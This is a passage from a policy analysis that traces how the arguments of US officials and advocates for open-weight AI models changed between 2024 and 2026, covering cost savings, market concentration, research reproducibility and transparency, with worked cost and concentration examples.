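However, commercial interest does not predict every signature. Wang thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not signed because the letter encourages customers to use those companies' expensive models less. But OpenAI had signed by the time Xinhua reported on the letter, and Google signed later. Both had open-weight models of their own to defend and little to lose by signing. Advocates other than companies also argued from rivalry with China. Just Security reviewed the 2025 submissions and found concern about China in nearly all of them. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit that had joined Mozilla's 2024 letter to the Commerce Department, warned that restricting open models would give leadership to foreign adversaries.

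Financial interests explain why companies kept asking for the same policy, but they are consistent with both explanations of why the companies' reasons changed. They are also a reason for officials to check each premise themselves. If Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, Meta's 2025 argument would lose its main premise, but Meta wanted the same policy before DeepSeek was well known and would probably still want it.

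## Innovation, cost and control over one's own data

The argument that changed least between the two administrations is about the people who build with AI or use it. Its premises are that adapting an existing model costs far less than training one, that a firm running a model on its own machines keeps its sensitive data in-house, that no vendor can cut that firm off or raise its price, and that these gains are large enough to matter to the economy. Advocates still rely on this argument. In December 2026 the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models and cited lower AI costs across industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

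### The premises in 2024 and 2025

The 2024 wording below comes from NTIA, and the 2025 wording from the Action Plan's text on AGORA.

| Premise | July 2024 | July 2025 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapting is far cheaper than training | "significantly less technical knowledge, resources, and computing power" | "startups can use them flexibly" | Kept, but only implied |
| Local use keeps data in-house | "more control over sensitive data used in fine-tuning" | "sensitive data that they cannot send to closed model vendors" | Kept |
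| No vendor can cut users off or reprice them | incumbents "may cut off API access to start-ups" | "without being dependent on a closed model provider" | Recast |
| The gains matter to the economy | open-source sharing "has added trillions to the global economy" | "unique value for innovation" | Kept, without the evidence |

On the first premise, NTIA expected the cost gap between adapting a model and training one to keep widening. The White House did not mention cost, but flexibility would hardly have "unique value" if startups could afford to train their own models. Interconnects read the White House's sentence the same way, explaining that startups use open models largely because pretraining (the first and most expensive stage of training) costs so much.

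The White House stated the second premise more strongly than NTIA had. NTIA wrote that keeping data in-house "can be important", whereas the White House wrote that many organizations "cannot" send their data to a closed vendor. That may be true of some, but others with security concerns sign contracts directly with closed providers.

The third premise changed most. NTIA had in mind a large company that cuts off a startup because the startup competes with it. The White House named no motive, so its version also covers a vendor that raises prices, retires a model or goes out of business. Customers learned in 2026 that a government can also cut off access, when the US briefly suspended foreign access to Fable 5, then Anthropic's most advanced model, on national security grounds, according to Nolan's *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026). That July, PYMNTS's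 *Trump AI Restrictions Spur Shift Toward Open-Source Models* (2026) reported that the administration's limits on access to advanced American models were increasing companies' interest in open ones. Having the weights protects a firm against losing access to the version it has downloaded, but the developer can still keep the next version private.

NTIA argued for the fourth premise by analogy with open-source software, but cautioned that users would also need computing power, data and skilled staff to benefit fully. The White House did not repeat that caution and gave no figure.

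### How much open models save

Neither administration measured the gain. The most detailed attempt to do so is *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, by the economists Nagle and Yue (2025). They used data from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to any of several hundred models. For May to September 2025, they collected each model's daily use and its price per million tokens (a token is a piece of text, roughly a word). They then matched the models to their scores on standard tests.

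Weighted by use, open models cost $0.23 per million tokens, 87% less than the $1.86 for closed models. Nagle and Yue attributed this mostly to competition between hosts. Sixteen companies offered DeepSeek-V3, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft sold access to GPT-5. Open models averaged about 90% of closed models' score on GPQA, a test of PhD-level science. In the first half of 2024, the best open model took an average of 27 weeks to match the best closed one on that test, and a year later it took 13. Closed models still accounted for about 80% of tokens and 96% of revenue.

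To put a value on this, they looked for closed models that a cheaper open model outscored in the same week, and calculated what users would have saved by switching. Alibaba's open model Qwen 235B, for example, beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on science and coding tests at about a tenth of the price. Switching in every such case would have cut total spending on OpenRouter by about 71%. Extended to the whole market, the estimated saving was $24.8 billion for 2025, or between $20.1 billion and $48.3 billion under other assumptions.

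The $24.8 billion is money that users could have saved but did not. Nagle and Yue also estimated that users of open models would have paid $350 million to $1.23 billion more if those models had not existed, or 1% to 3.5% of market spending. That is a better estimate of what open models were saving people in 2025. Both figures assume that OpenRouter, with just under 1% of the market, is typical of the rest. Users could also have saved some of the $24.8 billion by using newer, cheaper closed models.

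The larger figure is also based on the assumption that buyers should care only about price and test scores. Nagle and Yue acknowledged that this is incomplete and listed other possible reasons for staying with closed models, including the work of switching, legal protection, security worries and habit. Their data could not separate these. One startup founder interviewed for WNYC's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* saw no point in saving a few dollars on a model and then spending weeks fixing its mistakes. Nagle is affiliated with the Linux Foundation, which signed the July 2026 letter in favor of open weights.

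However, the study left out fine-tuned models and models that firms run on their own machines, the uses that the first two premises are about. There are at least some examples of fine-tuning. Nolan reported that Thomson Reuters had moved document-review work from Anthropic's Claude to a model it built by adapting one of Alibaba's. Harvey, a legal technology company, adapted Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and announced that the result beat Fable 5 on complex legal tasks. These are two companies' accounts of their own successes, so they show that cheap adaptation can work but not how often it does.

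### How much people use them

The usage shares Nagle and Yue found are already out of date. The investor Tunguz put open-weight models at 69% of OpenRouter's classified tokens in mid-2026, up from about 21% in the 2025 study. Gillin (2026) reports in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* that their share on a similar service, run by the software company Vercel, rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026.

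Both services attract developers who can change models with little effort, but businesses as a whole have switched much less. Nolan cited data from Ramp, which tracks business spending, showing that the share of AI-buying businesses paying for platforms that host open models rose only from 4.5% in January 2026 to 6.1% in July. Spending on OpenAI and Anthropic had not suffered. In a survey of more than 950 developers for Mozilla, 79% used open models but only 51% had put them into production, compared with 63% for closed models.

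These numbers are compatible because a few firms with highly automated work can use very large numbers of cheap tokens. Spending data also omit some use, since a firm that downloads a model and runs it on its own computers may pay no AI company.

Switching models was already easy on OpenRouter in 2025, so something else must explain the rise there, most likely a change in the quality of open models or in what developers knew about them. By July 2026, Kimi K3 scored 57 on an index of general ability, compared with 61 for the best closed model, according to NeuronFeed's summary of Mozilla's research. The gap was wider in professional knowledge work. Open models typically cost about a third as much as comparable closed ones, a large discount, though smaller than Nagle and Yue's 87%.

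### A worked example

Suppose an insurer wants a model to read a million claim files a month, each about 10,000 tokens long, for a total of 10 billion tokens. According to Park, in July 2026 OpenAI charged $5.00 per million input tokens for GPT-5.5, while the open model DeepSeek V4 Flash cost $0.14 through a hosted service.

The insurer could also run a model itself. This example assumes that it rents GPUs, the chips that run AI models, for $2.50 an hour each and needs one and a half extra engineers at $200,000 a year each. A small open model might fit on one server with eight GPUs, while Kimi K3 needs at least eight such servers, as NeuronFeed noted.

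| Option | Model or computing, per month | Extra staff, per month | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed service (GPT-5.5) | $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 |
| Open model on another company's servers | $1,400 | $0 | $1,400 |
| Small open model, self-hosted | $14,600 | $25,000 | $39,600 |
| Kimi K3, self-hosted | $116,800 | $25,000 | $141,800 |

Running the small model in-house costs the insurer about a fifth less than the closed service. But the servers and engineers cost the same however few files the insurer processes, so the closed service is cheaper below about 7.9 billion tokens a month. For Kimi K3, the break-even point is about 28 billion tokens a month. Both break-even points depend heavily on the closed model's price and on the assumed salaries and rental price.

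They also assume that every model does the job equally well. If an open model made mistakes in 1% more of the files, and each mistake cost $5 of a clerk's time to correct, the corrections would cost $50,000 a month, which would eliminate the saving from either of the cheaper options. The example leaves out charges for the text a model writes, which would make both paid services somewhat more expensive.

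Running an open model on another company's servers is by far the cheapest option. It also gives the insurer most of the independence the White House wanted for startups, because another host can offer the same model if one raises its price. But the insurer has to send its claim files to the host. Keeping them in-house costs an extra $38,200 a month in this example, so a firm that wants control over its data may have to give up most of the saving.

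This matters most for small firms, which have too few files to spread the fixed costs over. If NTIA helps them adopt open models, as the White House wanted, many will probably use a hosting provider. But size may not be the main obstacle. In the survey for Mozilla, large companies were barely more likely than small ones to have deployed open models, and the firm that ran the survey blamed a lack of mature tools and support.

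### Why the argument does not favor American models

None of the four premises depends on which country a model comes from. Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States and has paid Alibaba nothing, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). It can adapt the model cheaply and keep its data on those servers, and nobody can take the downloaded copy away. Thomson Reuters and Harvey also started from Chinese models. If the government made such firms switch to American open models that were worse or more expensive, they would lose part of the benefit claimed for open weights. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China found that no American open model could compete at the price and performance buyers wanted.

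So the argument supports keeping good open models available, whoever makes them. The White House based its preference for American models on values and global standards instead.

A defender of American models can reply that buyers also value security and a reliable supply. On security, the chairmen of the two House committees argued that a company that adopts a model also brings in the "priorities, assumptions, and choices" of its developers. On supply, they warned that some Chinese licences now require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's best models.

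The security point adds a premise that the original argument lacks, that a model's origin can make it dangerous even when an American firm runs it on American servers. This premise must be about the model's behavior, because the committees accepted that running a model in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China. Nagle and Yue listed confusion between foreign models and foreign hosts among the misconceptions that may deter buyers. Evidence about cost and convenience cannot show whether the premise is true.

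The supply point extends the third premise from the version a firm has already downloaded to the versions it will want later. It also assumes that Chinese developers are more likely than American ones to stop releasing weights. American companies can stop too, so worry about supply is more a reason to have several sources than to have an American one. The disruption from a cut-off also varies by use. IANS reported that DoorDash told the committees it would need six months to replace one Chinese model built into a larger system but could switch most of its other uses almost immediately.

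Even if both premises hold, buyers could weigh security and supply for themselves, and in July 2025 Interconnects described larger companies as more hesitant than startups to adopt Chinese models. A government preference is justified only if buyers misjudge the risks or other people bear some of the harm. Buyers do sometimes lack the information they need. The coding company Anysphere built its Composer 2 model on one from Moonshot AI, and this became public only when an outside developer identified the underlying model. The committees proposed an "AI bill of materials" listing the models in a product. This would help uninformed buyers whichever country the models came from, but it would not address harm to other people.

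## Competition and the concentration of power

In 2024 officials and advocates argued that open weights would help keep control of AI from resting with too few companies, a problem no single company can solve through its own choice of model. Their economic argument was that open weights lower the cost of entering the market and hold prices down. Their political argument was that a few companies should not control a technology with so many uses. The economic argument has lasted better in government than the political one.

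### The economic and political arguments in 2024

The economic argument starts from the fact that AI models, like books and television shows, are expensive to make and cheap to copy, as NTIA explained in *Competition, Innovation, and Research*, a chapter of its 2024 report. In such markets, a successful company can use its resources to improve its product, drive out rivals and gain more of the market. Few organizations can match what the leading developers spend. Training OpenAI's GPT-4 cost about $100 million. Meta expected to spend more than $7 billion on GPUs in 2024 alone, while the funding request for NAIRR, the public program for researchers, was $2.6 billion over six years.

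Open weights spare a startup that expense. They also make it easier to change suppliers, whereas a startup that has built its product around a closed model may have to rebuild it to switch. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust and consumer protection law, made a similar case in a July 10, 2024 post, *On Open-Weights Foundation Models*. In a passage NTIA quoted, they wrote that open weights could increase competition and consumer choice and lower costs, as open-source software had.

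Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, took this up two weeks later in a speech to startup founders, *Remarks by Chair Lina M. Khan* (Khan, 2024). She said open weights could "liberate start-ups from the arbitrary whims of closed developers and cloud gatekeepers". She also expected them to free venture capital for new applications, since fewer startups would have to pay for training. But she warned that some companies use openness to attract developers and then close their platforms once those developers depend on them, a strategy she called "open-first, closed-later". A licence can also stop users from competing with the company that wrote it.

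Officials stated the political argument less fully. Khan told the founders that in an open market the best ideas win "without needing to bow down to any existing monopolist", a claim about power as well as price. NTIA worried about "algorithmic monoculture", in which a vast range of products depends on one or a few models, and listed centralized cultural power among the possible harms. The American Civil Liberties Union and other groups told NTIA that spreading control over bottlenecks can let more voices be heard.

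Competition can satisfy the economic argument without preventing the concentration of power. Three companies that compete hard might sell AI very cheaply and still decide between them what the technology will and won't do.

### The Republican argument before 2025

Some Republicans also worried about large companies' power over AI, but they saw regulation as a way for those companies to gain more power. JD Vance, then a senator, told a Senate hearing in July 2024 that the heads of large technology companies often describe terrible dangers and urge Congress to regulate quickly. He feared that the resulting rules would be "to the advantage of those incumbents", VentureBeat reported. Vance did support the FTC's antitrust cases, and Third Way, a center-left think tank, placed him to the left of many Democrats on that issue.

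Supporters of open models welcomed Vance's remarks, and one credited him with the line "The solution is open source". VentureBeat could not find the line in the transcript, though Vance may have said it elsewhere. Clark's *A Venture Capitalist Heads to the White House* also reported that Vance supported open-source AI. But the remarks VentureBeat quoted were about regulation, and they support the case for open models only because open models are one way to challenge incumbents.

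The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz combined this argument with NTIA's. In its comment to NTIA, the firm wrote that open models do not restrict AI to "gatekeeper companies with the most market power". Axios (2024) reported in May that the firm and Y Combinator were stepping up visits to lawmakers, as part of a push by smaller and open-source AI companies. Two years later, Andreessen Horowitz's *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026) said that open source "combats market concentration" and quoted NTIA on decentralizing market control. It also criticized SB 1047, an unsuccessful California bill, for requiring developers to monitor and control what others did with their models.

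That criticism is stronger than the general claim that regulation protects incumbents. Lawmakers can exempt small companies from ordinary compliance costs, but a duty to monitor how models are used burdens open developers of any size, because they cannot monitor the use of weights they have published. And if NTIA was right that high fixed costs push AI markets toward concentration, leaving those markets unregulated will not prevent it.

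### Officials on competition since 2025

In the Action Plan, the White House kept the argument about dependence on a closed provider but left out the argument that a concentrated market harms the public. Even when it proposed a financial market for computing power, it did not mention the power of the companies that own the computers.

Two months later, Gail Slater, who then ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, brought back the argument about concentration. *Winning the Race in Artificial Intelligence Through Real Competition* quoted the White House's sentence on dependence and added that building on open models "removes a significant barrier to entry for startups and Little Tech". This is almost the same as the 2024 economic argument. Like Khan, Slater added a condition, that a model is not truly open source if a single vendor maintains it while exerting "unwarranted influence"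 and imposing restrictions. Most leading open-weight models each come from a single vendor, so whether they meet this condition depends largely on what counts as unwarranted.

Slater also gave the political argument a new premise. She quoted Supreme Court Justice Clarence Thomas on digital platforms' "concentrated control of so much speech" and said that control over AI might become even more concentrated. The preferences of a few underlying models could shape a wide range of products, a risk she connected to the White House's warning about "top-down ideological bias". NTIA had feared that using the same model in many products would shut out the same communities everywhere, while Slater feared that it would shut out the same viewpoints. She proposed competition in general as the remedy and mentioned open models only in the economic part of the speech.

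In another speech that month, Slater warned against backing monopolies in the name of national security, according to Mintz's *Assistant Attorney General Gail Slater's Keynote Address* (2025). Her warning was awkward for an administration whose stated aim was American dominance in AI. Slater left in February 2026. Semafor's *US government's antitrust chief ousted* (2026) attributed her removal to a series of disputes she lost with senior officials who wanted lighter regulation. The latest dispute concerned the ticketing company Live Nation, so her removal does not show that the administration rejected her view of AI.

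The FTC has moved further from its 2024 position. It removed its staff post on open weights, along with at least two other AI posts from Khan's time, according to Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan's Thoughts on AI*. The removal does not mean that the agency now holds the opposite view, and it does not seem to have published another statement on open weights.

Andrew Ferguson, Khan's successor, has spoken mostly about competition in AI as a whole. In January 2025, three days before Trump took office, the FTC (2025) published a staff report on the largest cloud companies' partnerships with AI developers. Ferguson and another Republican commissioner responded that AI was a challenge to "Big Tech firms' dominance" and that the agency must not rush to regulate it, according to White & Case's *Eyes on AI*. Khan had feared that incumbents would use a moment of upheaval to strengthen their position,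 but Ferguson hoped AI would weaken it. The partnerships give less reason for that hope, because a new AI company that relies on a large cloud company for money and computing power is not fully independent of it.

Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reported in August that Ferguson considered competition among developers of language models "pretty ferocious" and saw the biggest risks in chips, power and construction. If he is right, open weights are not much needed to keep the model market competitive, and they can do little to increase competition in chips, power and construction. But open models may be part of why competition among model developers is so fierce.

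In September 2026 Ferguson made an argument much like Vance's. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called for an antitrust exemption so that rival companies could coordinate a slower pace of AI development. Ferguson, giving a personal opinion and not naming Anthropic, said that companies asking for both regulation and an exemption want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Later that month the FTC decided to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic, but *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) described an inquiry into harm to consumers, which is separate from market power.

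### Whether open weights decentralize AI

The sentence about decentralizing market control that Ramaswamy and Perault quoted comes from NTIA's executive summary. In the corresponding chapter, NTIA wrote only that open models "may decentralize the downstream AI application market", meaning the market for products built on models, not the market for the most advanced models.

David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker raised the best-known objection in *Open (For Business)* (2023), which NTIA quoted in its notes. They argued that computing costs are a major barrier to reusing even the most open AI systems, because training a large model and serving it to the public are both expensive. They also argued that technology companies can use open projects to entrench themselves, by setting the standards that everyone else follows and benefiting from contributors' free labor.

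Data and distribution are concentrated too. Companies that run closed models can learn from their users' conversations, which companies that only publish weights generally do not see. According to Slater, the judge in the Google search case found that Google's data gave it a key advantage over AI companies and ordered Google to share some of it with competitors, data that open weights would not have given them. The American Civil Liberties Union and its co-signers pointed out to NTIA that nothing requires the big cloud companies to host open models, and that they might favor their own models.

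Open weights can make one part of the AI industry less concentrated while leaving others unchanged. Antitrust agencies often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all companies' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and the 2023 US merger guidelines treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Suppose, for example, that every customer uses the same open model, sixteen equal-sized hosts sell access to it, and the hosts rent their machines from three equal-sized cloud companies.

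| Part of the industry | Companies | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts that sell access to the model | 16 | 625 |
| Cloud companies that rent machines to the hosts | 3 | 3,333 |
| Developers of the model | 1 | 10,000 |

Defenders of the economic argument can point to the first row. Customers pay the hosts, and Nagle and Yue attributed the low prices of open models mostly to competition between hosts. But those prices cannot fall below what the hosts pay for machines, so the three cloud companies still have some power over what customers pay.

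The third row overstates the developer's power, since a developer cannot raise the price of a model it has given away. But the developer still decides what its next model will be like and whether to publish the weights. NTIA acknowledged that an open model could create a monoculture of its own if enough people adopted it. The adoption of Alibaba's Qwen models makes this a real possibility. They passed 700 million downloads on Hugging Face in January 2026, which made them the most widely adopted open models in the world, according to Ramaswamy and Perault.

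How much this matters depends on how many other companies could train a model as good. In the United States, money for training is concentrated in a few companies. OpenAI and Anthropic, which mainly sell closed models, received over 60% of the venture capital committed to American startups in the first half of 2026, according to Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* (2026). Khan had hoped that open weights would free venture capital for new applications. Axios also reported that enthusiasm for open models was making investors' expected profits look less certain, which is consistent with open models holding prices down.

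The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax are evidence against the strongest form of the objection, that good open models have to come from the very largest technology companies. Fortune (2026) reported that by March 2026 they had released open models that came close to the leading American systems and often worked well on limited hardware. Developing such models is still far beyond the means of an ordinary startup. Ramaswamy and Perault wanted the government to fund open models and provide affordable computing power, which would be less necessary if publishing weights were enough to open up the market.

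Open weights decentralize hosting and the market for applications. They add some competition among developers, but there is little sign that they loosen control of chips, cloud computing or data.

### How each argument has fared

The economic argument survives in government, but in a changed form. The White House based its version on a single customer's dependence on its supplier. Slater kept the 2024 premise about barriers to entry, but she has left, and Ferguson sees the main problems elsewhere. Vance's argument about regulation has survived with its premises unchanged. It gives officials a reason to leave open developers alone, but not to help them. Outside government, advocates such as Andreessen Horowitz still make the economic argument in its original form.

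The White House dropped the political argument from its case for open models. Slater recast that argument as a concern about viewpoints, and no senior official seems to have connected it with open weights since she left.

Some of the largest technology companies now support the political argument. Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed the letter Microsoft published in July 2026, which warns against leaving "critical technology in the hands of a few providers", meaning those that sell closed models. The signatories did not propose limiting any company's share of cloud computing, chips or data, where several of them are dominant.

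Supporting open models can be good business for a cloud company. When Microsoft backed the release of Meta's Llama 2 in 2023, despite its large investment in OpenAI, a spokesperson said that offering a choice of models would help Microsoft remain the place where developers go to run AI. Khan had wanted to free startups from both closed developers and "cloud gatekeepers", but the cloud companies that signed the letter have adopted only the part of her argument about closed developers.

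## Research access and public transparency

Two more arguments for open weights concern people who study AI models rather than build products with them. One is that scientists need a model's weights to do research that others can repeat. The other is that the public needs models it can inspect, so that it can hold developers to account for bias, invasions of privacy and civil rights violations. Accountability depends on information about the systems that banks, hospitals and government agencies use, while scientists can do useful work even on a model that nobody else uses. Advocates often treat the two arguments as one because both call for access by outsiders.

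The Trump administration has kept the research argument and started to act on it. It no longer gives accountability as a reason to publish weights, although it has asked AI companies for a different kind of transparency.

### What researchers can do with weights

A closed service usually returns little more than the model's answer. Researchers who have the weights can record the calculations inside a model as it processes a sentence, change some of them and see how the answer changes. They can fine-tune two copies of a model on data that differ in only one respect, so that any consistent difference in behavior probably comes from the difference in the data. Some closed providers sell fine-tuning, but they control the procedure. Researchers with the weights can also store a model and test the same version years later.

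A fixed version matters to political scientists, who now use language models to label large collections of text, for instance by sorting speeches by topic. Research assistants used to do this by hand. Barrie, Palmer and Spirling tested how consistent such labels are by repeating the same tasks over several months, with several models and with crowd workers. According to Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, the models' labels varied more from run to run than the workers' did, except those from a locally installed copy of Meta's open-weight Llama, which varied less.

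The most useful version of this test is for another team to repeat the work years later with the same model. This would not be possible with a closed service, whose owner may have updated or withdrawn the model by then. Using a newer model is risky because the choice of model can change a study's conclusion. In tests on three datasets, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera found that how researchers measured something could reverse the sign of a statistical result. A study might report that politicians' speeches had grown more hostile when another model's labels would suggest the opposite.

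Even with the weights, a second team may not get identical labels, because language models choose their words partly at random. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera suggest counting a replication as successful if many runs produce the same distribution of results as before, which is hard to check once the original model is gone. They also warn that a model can give the same wrong answer consistently. They add that Barrie and colleagues compared several models with a single pool of workers, which may have made people look more consistent than they are.

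Much research can be done without access to a model's weights. A chemist can ask a closed model to suggest a compound, then make and test it, and nobody has to rerun the model to check the result. If a company promised to keep old versions of a closed model available for ten years, other teams could also repeat studies that used them, though still without seeing inside the model. In 2024 NTIA advised the government to help independent researchers get access to some closed models, so it did not regard publishing weights as the only way to support research.

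### What weights leave out

A model's weights do not show which texts the developer collected, what it filtered out or why it chose one design over another. Researchers can sometimes get a model to reproduce passages from its training data, but they cannot recover a full list of its sources. If a model does well on a science exam, they cannot tell from the weights whether it learned the science or was trained on the questions.

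Developers can disclose such things separately, and Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, measured how often they do. They checked the documentation of 41 releases, from 17 families of models, against 24 requirements about training. The 27 releases that offered weights but little else met 5.2 requirements on average. The 14 that also offered substantial access to code and data met 16.1. Part of this gap is true by definition, because Islam and Zaman sorted the releases by whether code and data were available. The individual requirements are more informative:

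| What the developer disclosed | Open-weight releases (of 27) | Open-source releases (of 14) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the training data | 23 | 14 |
| Purpose of the data processing | 14 | 14 |
| Training code | 0 | 14 |
| Enough information to replicate the data | 0 | 14 |
| Mix of subjects in the data | 0 | 3 |
| Mix of languages in the data | 2 | 0 |
| Overlap between training data and tests | 0 | 0 |

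A zero means only that no developer documented enough to meet the requirement. Some developers, for example, had checked for overlap with some of the tests they used, but not all.

Developers are not disclosing more over time either. When Islam and Zaman compared successive releases in the same family, disclosure fell in 11 of 24 cases and rose in six. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 to 3. Meta named the sources of Llama 1's training data and gave their proportions, but published no equivalent breakdown for the later versions in the study.

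The White House based its research argument on access to training data as well as weights. That is a problem because most open-weight models are released without their training data, which makes this an argument for open-source AI in the strict sense. The White House did not ask developers to publish their data, but elsewhere in the plan's text on AGORA, it recommended requiring federally funded researchers to disclose the non-sensitive datasets that AI models use in their work.

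### From NTIA's report to the Genesis models

In 2024 NTIA called openness the norm in academic research, where scholars build on one another's published work. It noted that companies had overtaken universities in AI research and thought that encouraging openness might reverse the trend. But published weights do not give a university more computing power. Leading universities had hundreds of advanced GPUs, while Meta expected to have 350,000 by the end of that year.

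After the Action Plan, the Trump administration went further than NTIA had proposed and began helping to build an open model for scientists. In 2024, NTIA had mentioned the Department of Energy's plan to use its supercomputers to assess the risks of advanced models. On August 7, 2026, the department launched the Genesis Open Models Initiative (Department of Energy, 2026). The initiative is part of the Genesis Mission, which Trump created by executive order in November 2025 to double the productivity of American science within a decade.

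In *About Genesis-Science-1*, the Department of Energy gives reasons for open weights much like the political scientists'. It says its laboratories may need to keep a specific version of a model for years, adapt it to a specialized field, run it on their own computers and avoid permanent dependence on an outside service. It adds that open-weight models still need evaluations, audit logs and other controls.

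So far the initiative has produced more preparation than results. The department is developing its first model, Genesis-Science-1, with Arcee AI, an American company that makes open-weight models. Arcee AI's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026) announced that the company had secured the computing power and would release the model "later this year". As of early December, it does not appear to have done so. The department has opened a website where universities, laboratories and companies can offer data and expertise, with the first deliveries due in August and September. In September, the Department of Energy (2026) still listed Arcee as its only partner on that website. The department gave no budget when it launched the initiative.

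The large sums in the news are for the Genesis Mission as a whole, and it is unclear how much of the money supports open models. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion across 278 projects. By October, the first year's total had reached 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026). Some of the money may come at the expense of other scientists. Press reports have accused the department of diverting research funds to the mission, but the mission's director, Darío Gil, disputes this, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026).

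The national laboratories gained another source of open models in May 2026, when Reflection AI, which aims to be the leading American developer of open-weight models, agreed to supply them. Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026) includes the quotation "You can't do scientific discovery on a closed model." The chemist's case shows that this is an overstatement, but it is nearly true for research that uses the model itself as the measuring instrument.

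Genesis-Science-1 may not meet the White House's standard of releasing both weights and training data. The department plans to release the weights, a technical report and demonstration materials, but does not list the training data. Contributors decide how others may use what they provide, so the department may be unable to publish all of it. Without the data, scientists could keep and adapt the model but could not reconstruct its training.

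### Accountability before 2025

NTIA argued that open weights help outsiders test models for discrimination, and mentioned the civil rights movement's long tradition of collaborative testing. Fair-housing groups, for example, have sent the same landlord pairs of applicants who differ only in race. Testers could similarly give a language model thousands of loan applications that differ only in the applicant's name.

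Outside researchers could do much of their testing on a closed model too, for as long as the company allowed it. With the weights, they don't need permission, and the company cannot change the model partway through a study. The bigger difficulty is that the published model is often not the system that makes the decisions. A bank that fine-tunes an open model on its own records runs a private version, and testing the original will not show how the bank treats applicants. Weights are also of limited help with privacy, because outsiders can probe a model for personal information it has memorized but cannot see whose data the developer collected.

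NTIA recognized part of this problem, warning that users could fine-tune away a model's safeguards against bias and then build the model into systems that affect people's rights, with no way to monitor the results. Companies would still have to obey civil rights law, whichever kind of model they used. But NTIA did not settle whether open weights would lead to more discrimination than they helped researchers find.

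So it did not rely on weights alone, but also advised the government to encourage audits and disclosure, and to compel them where appropriate. It particularly wanted independent or government audits of closed models more capable than the best open ones, as an early warning about later open models. It admitted that compelled disclosure could expose companies' confidential information, and that monitoring could be costly for small firms.

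Later measurements suggest that NTIA was right not to treat open weights as a substitute for disclosure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, including ones on training data, risk testing and how people use the models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41, though the 2025 index also made several indicators harder to satisfy. The five companies whose main models had open weights outscored the eight closed ones in every broad area, according to Stanford CRFM's project summary, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

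That lead depends heavily on one company. Based on the published scores, the open developers averaged about 50 and the closed ones about 35, but IBM alone scored 95, and without it the open average falls to about 39. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models have far more influence than IBM's, averaged 30, compared with about 40 for Anthropic, Google, Amazon and OpenAI. Companies that prepared their own reports for the index tended to score higher, and DeepSeek and Alibaba did not prepare any, so their scores may partly reflect a lack of interest in the exercise. Even so, whether a company publishes weights is a poor guide to what else it will disclose.

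### The order on "woke AI"

Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on July 23, 2025, the day the Action Plan came out. It requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Under the order, developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

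Vendors can meet the neutrality requirement by being open about such judgments. In the order, Trump told the government's budget office to let them do this by disclosing a model's system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a user types anything), specifications, evaluations or similar documents. He also told the office to "avoid requiring disclosure of specific model weights" where practicable. The order groups weights with "other sensitive technical data", treating them as something to protect rather than a way to inspect a model.

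The obvious reason to request documents rather than weights is to protect trade secrets, but documents are also more informative here. Under the order, officials want to know what a developer did intentionally, and the developer's written instructions are better evidence of that than billions of numerical weights. This is also a reason to doubt that publishing weights is enough to make a developer accountable.

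The order is stronger than NTIA's advice in one way. If a vendor breaks the contract terms and does not fix the problem, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model. But the order is much narrower. It applies only to federal purchases, allows exceptions for national security systems, and does not require vendors to publish anything. Trump wrote that the government should hesitate to regulate how models work in the private market.

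Concern about discrimination has not entirely disappeared. The order, as published in the Federal Register, lists discrimination by race or sex among the faults of "diversity, equity, and inclusion" in AI. Its examples concern what models write or draw, such as an image generator that changed the race of the Founding Fathers. NTIA had worried about models that help decide who gets a loan, medical care or a prison sentence. The order would not cover a private lender that used a biased model.

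The government therefore still sought transparency, but now mainly to inform federal buyers about ideological bias. The administration stopped using transparency as an argument for open weights, though Mozilla still listed accountability among its priorities in 2025. The order gives open developers no particular advantage, since a company can comply fully while keeping its weights private.

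## The DeepSeek release and the argument from rivalry with China

Rivalry with China can be a reason to withhold American weights or a reason to publish them. Chinese companies and soldiers can download whatever American developers publish, but if American developers publish nothing, people elsewhere may build on Chinese models. Officials were making both arguments before DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. The release changed how plausible each was, because it showed that China could produce strong open models of its own.

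### The two sides of the argument before 2025

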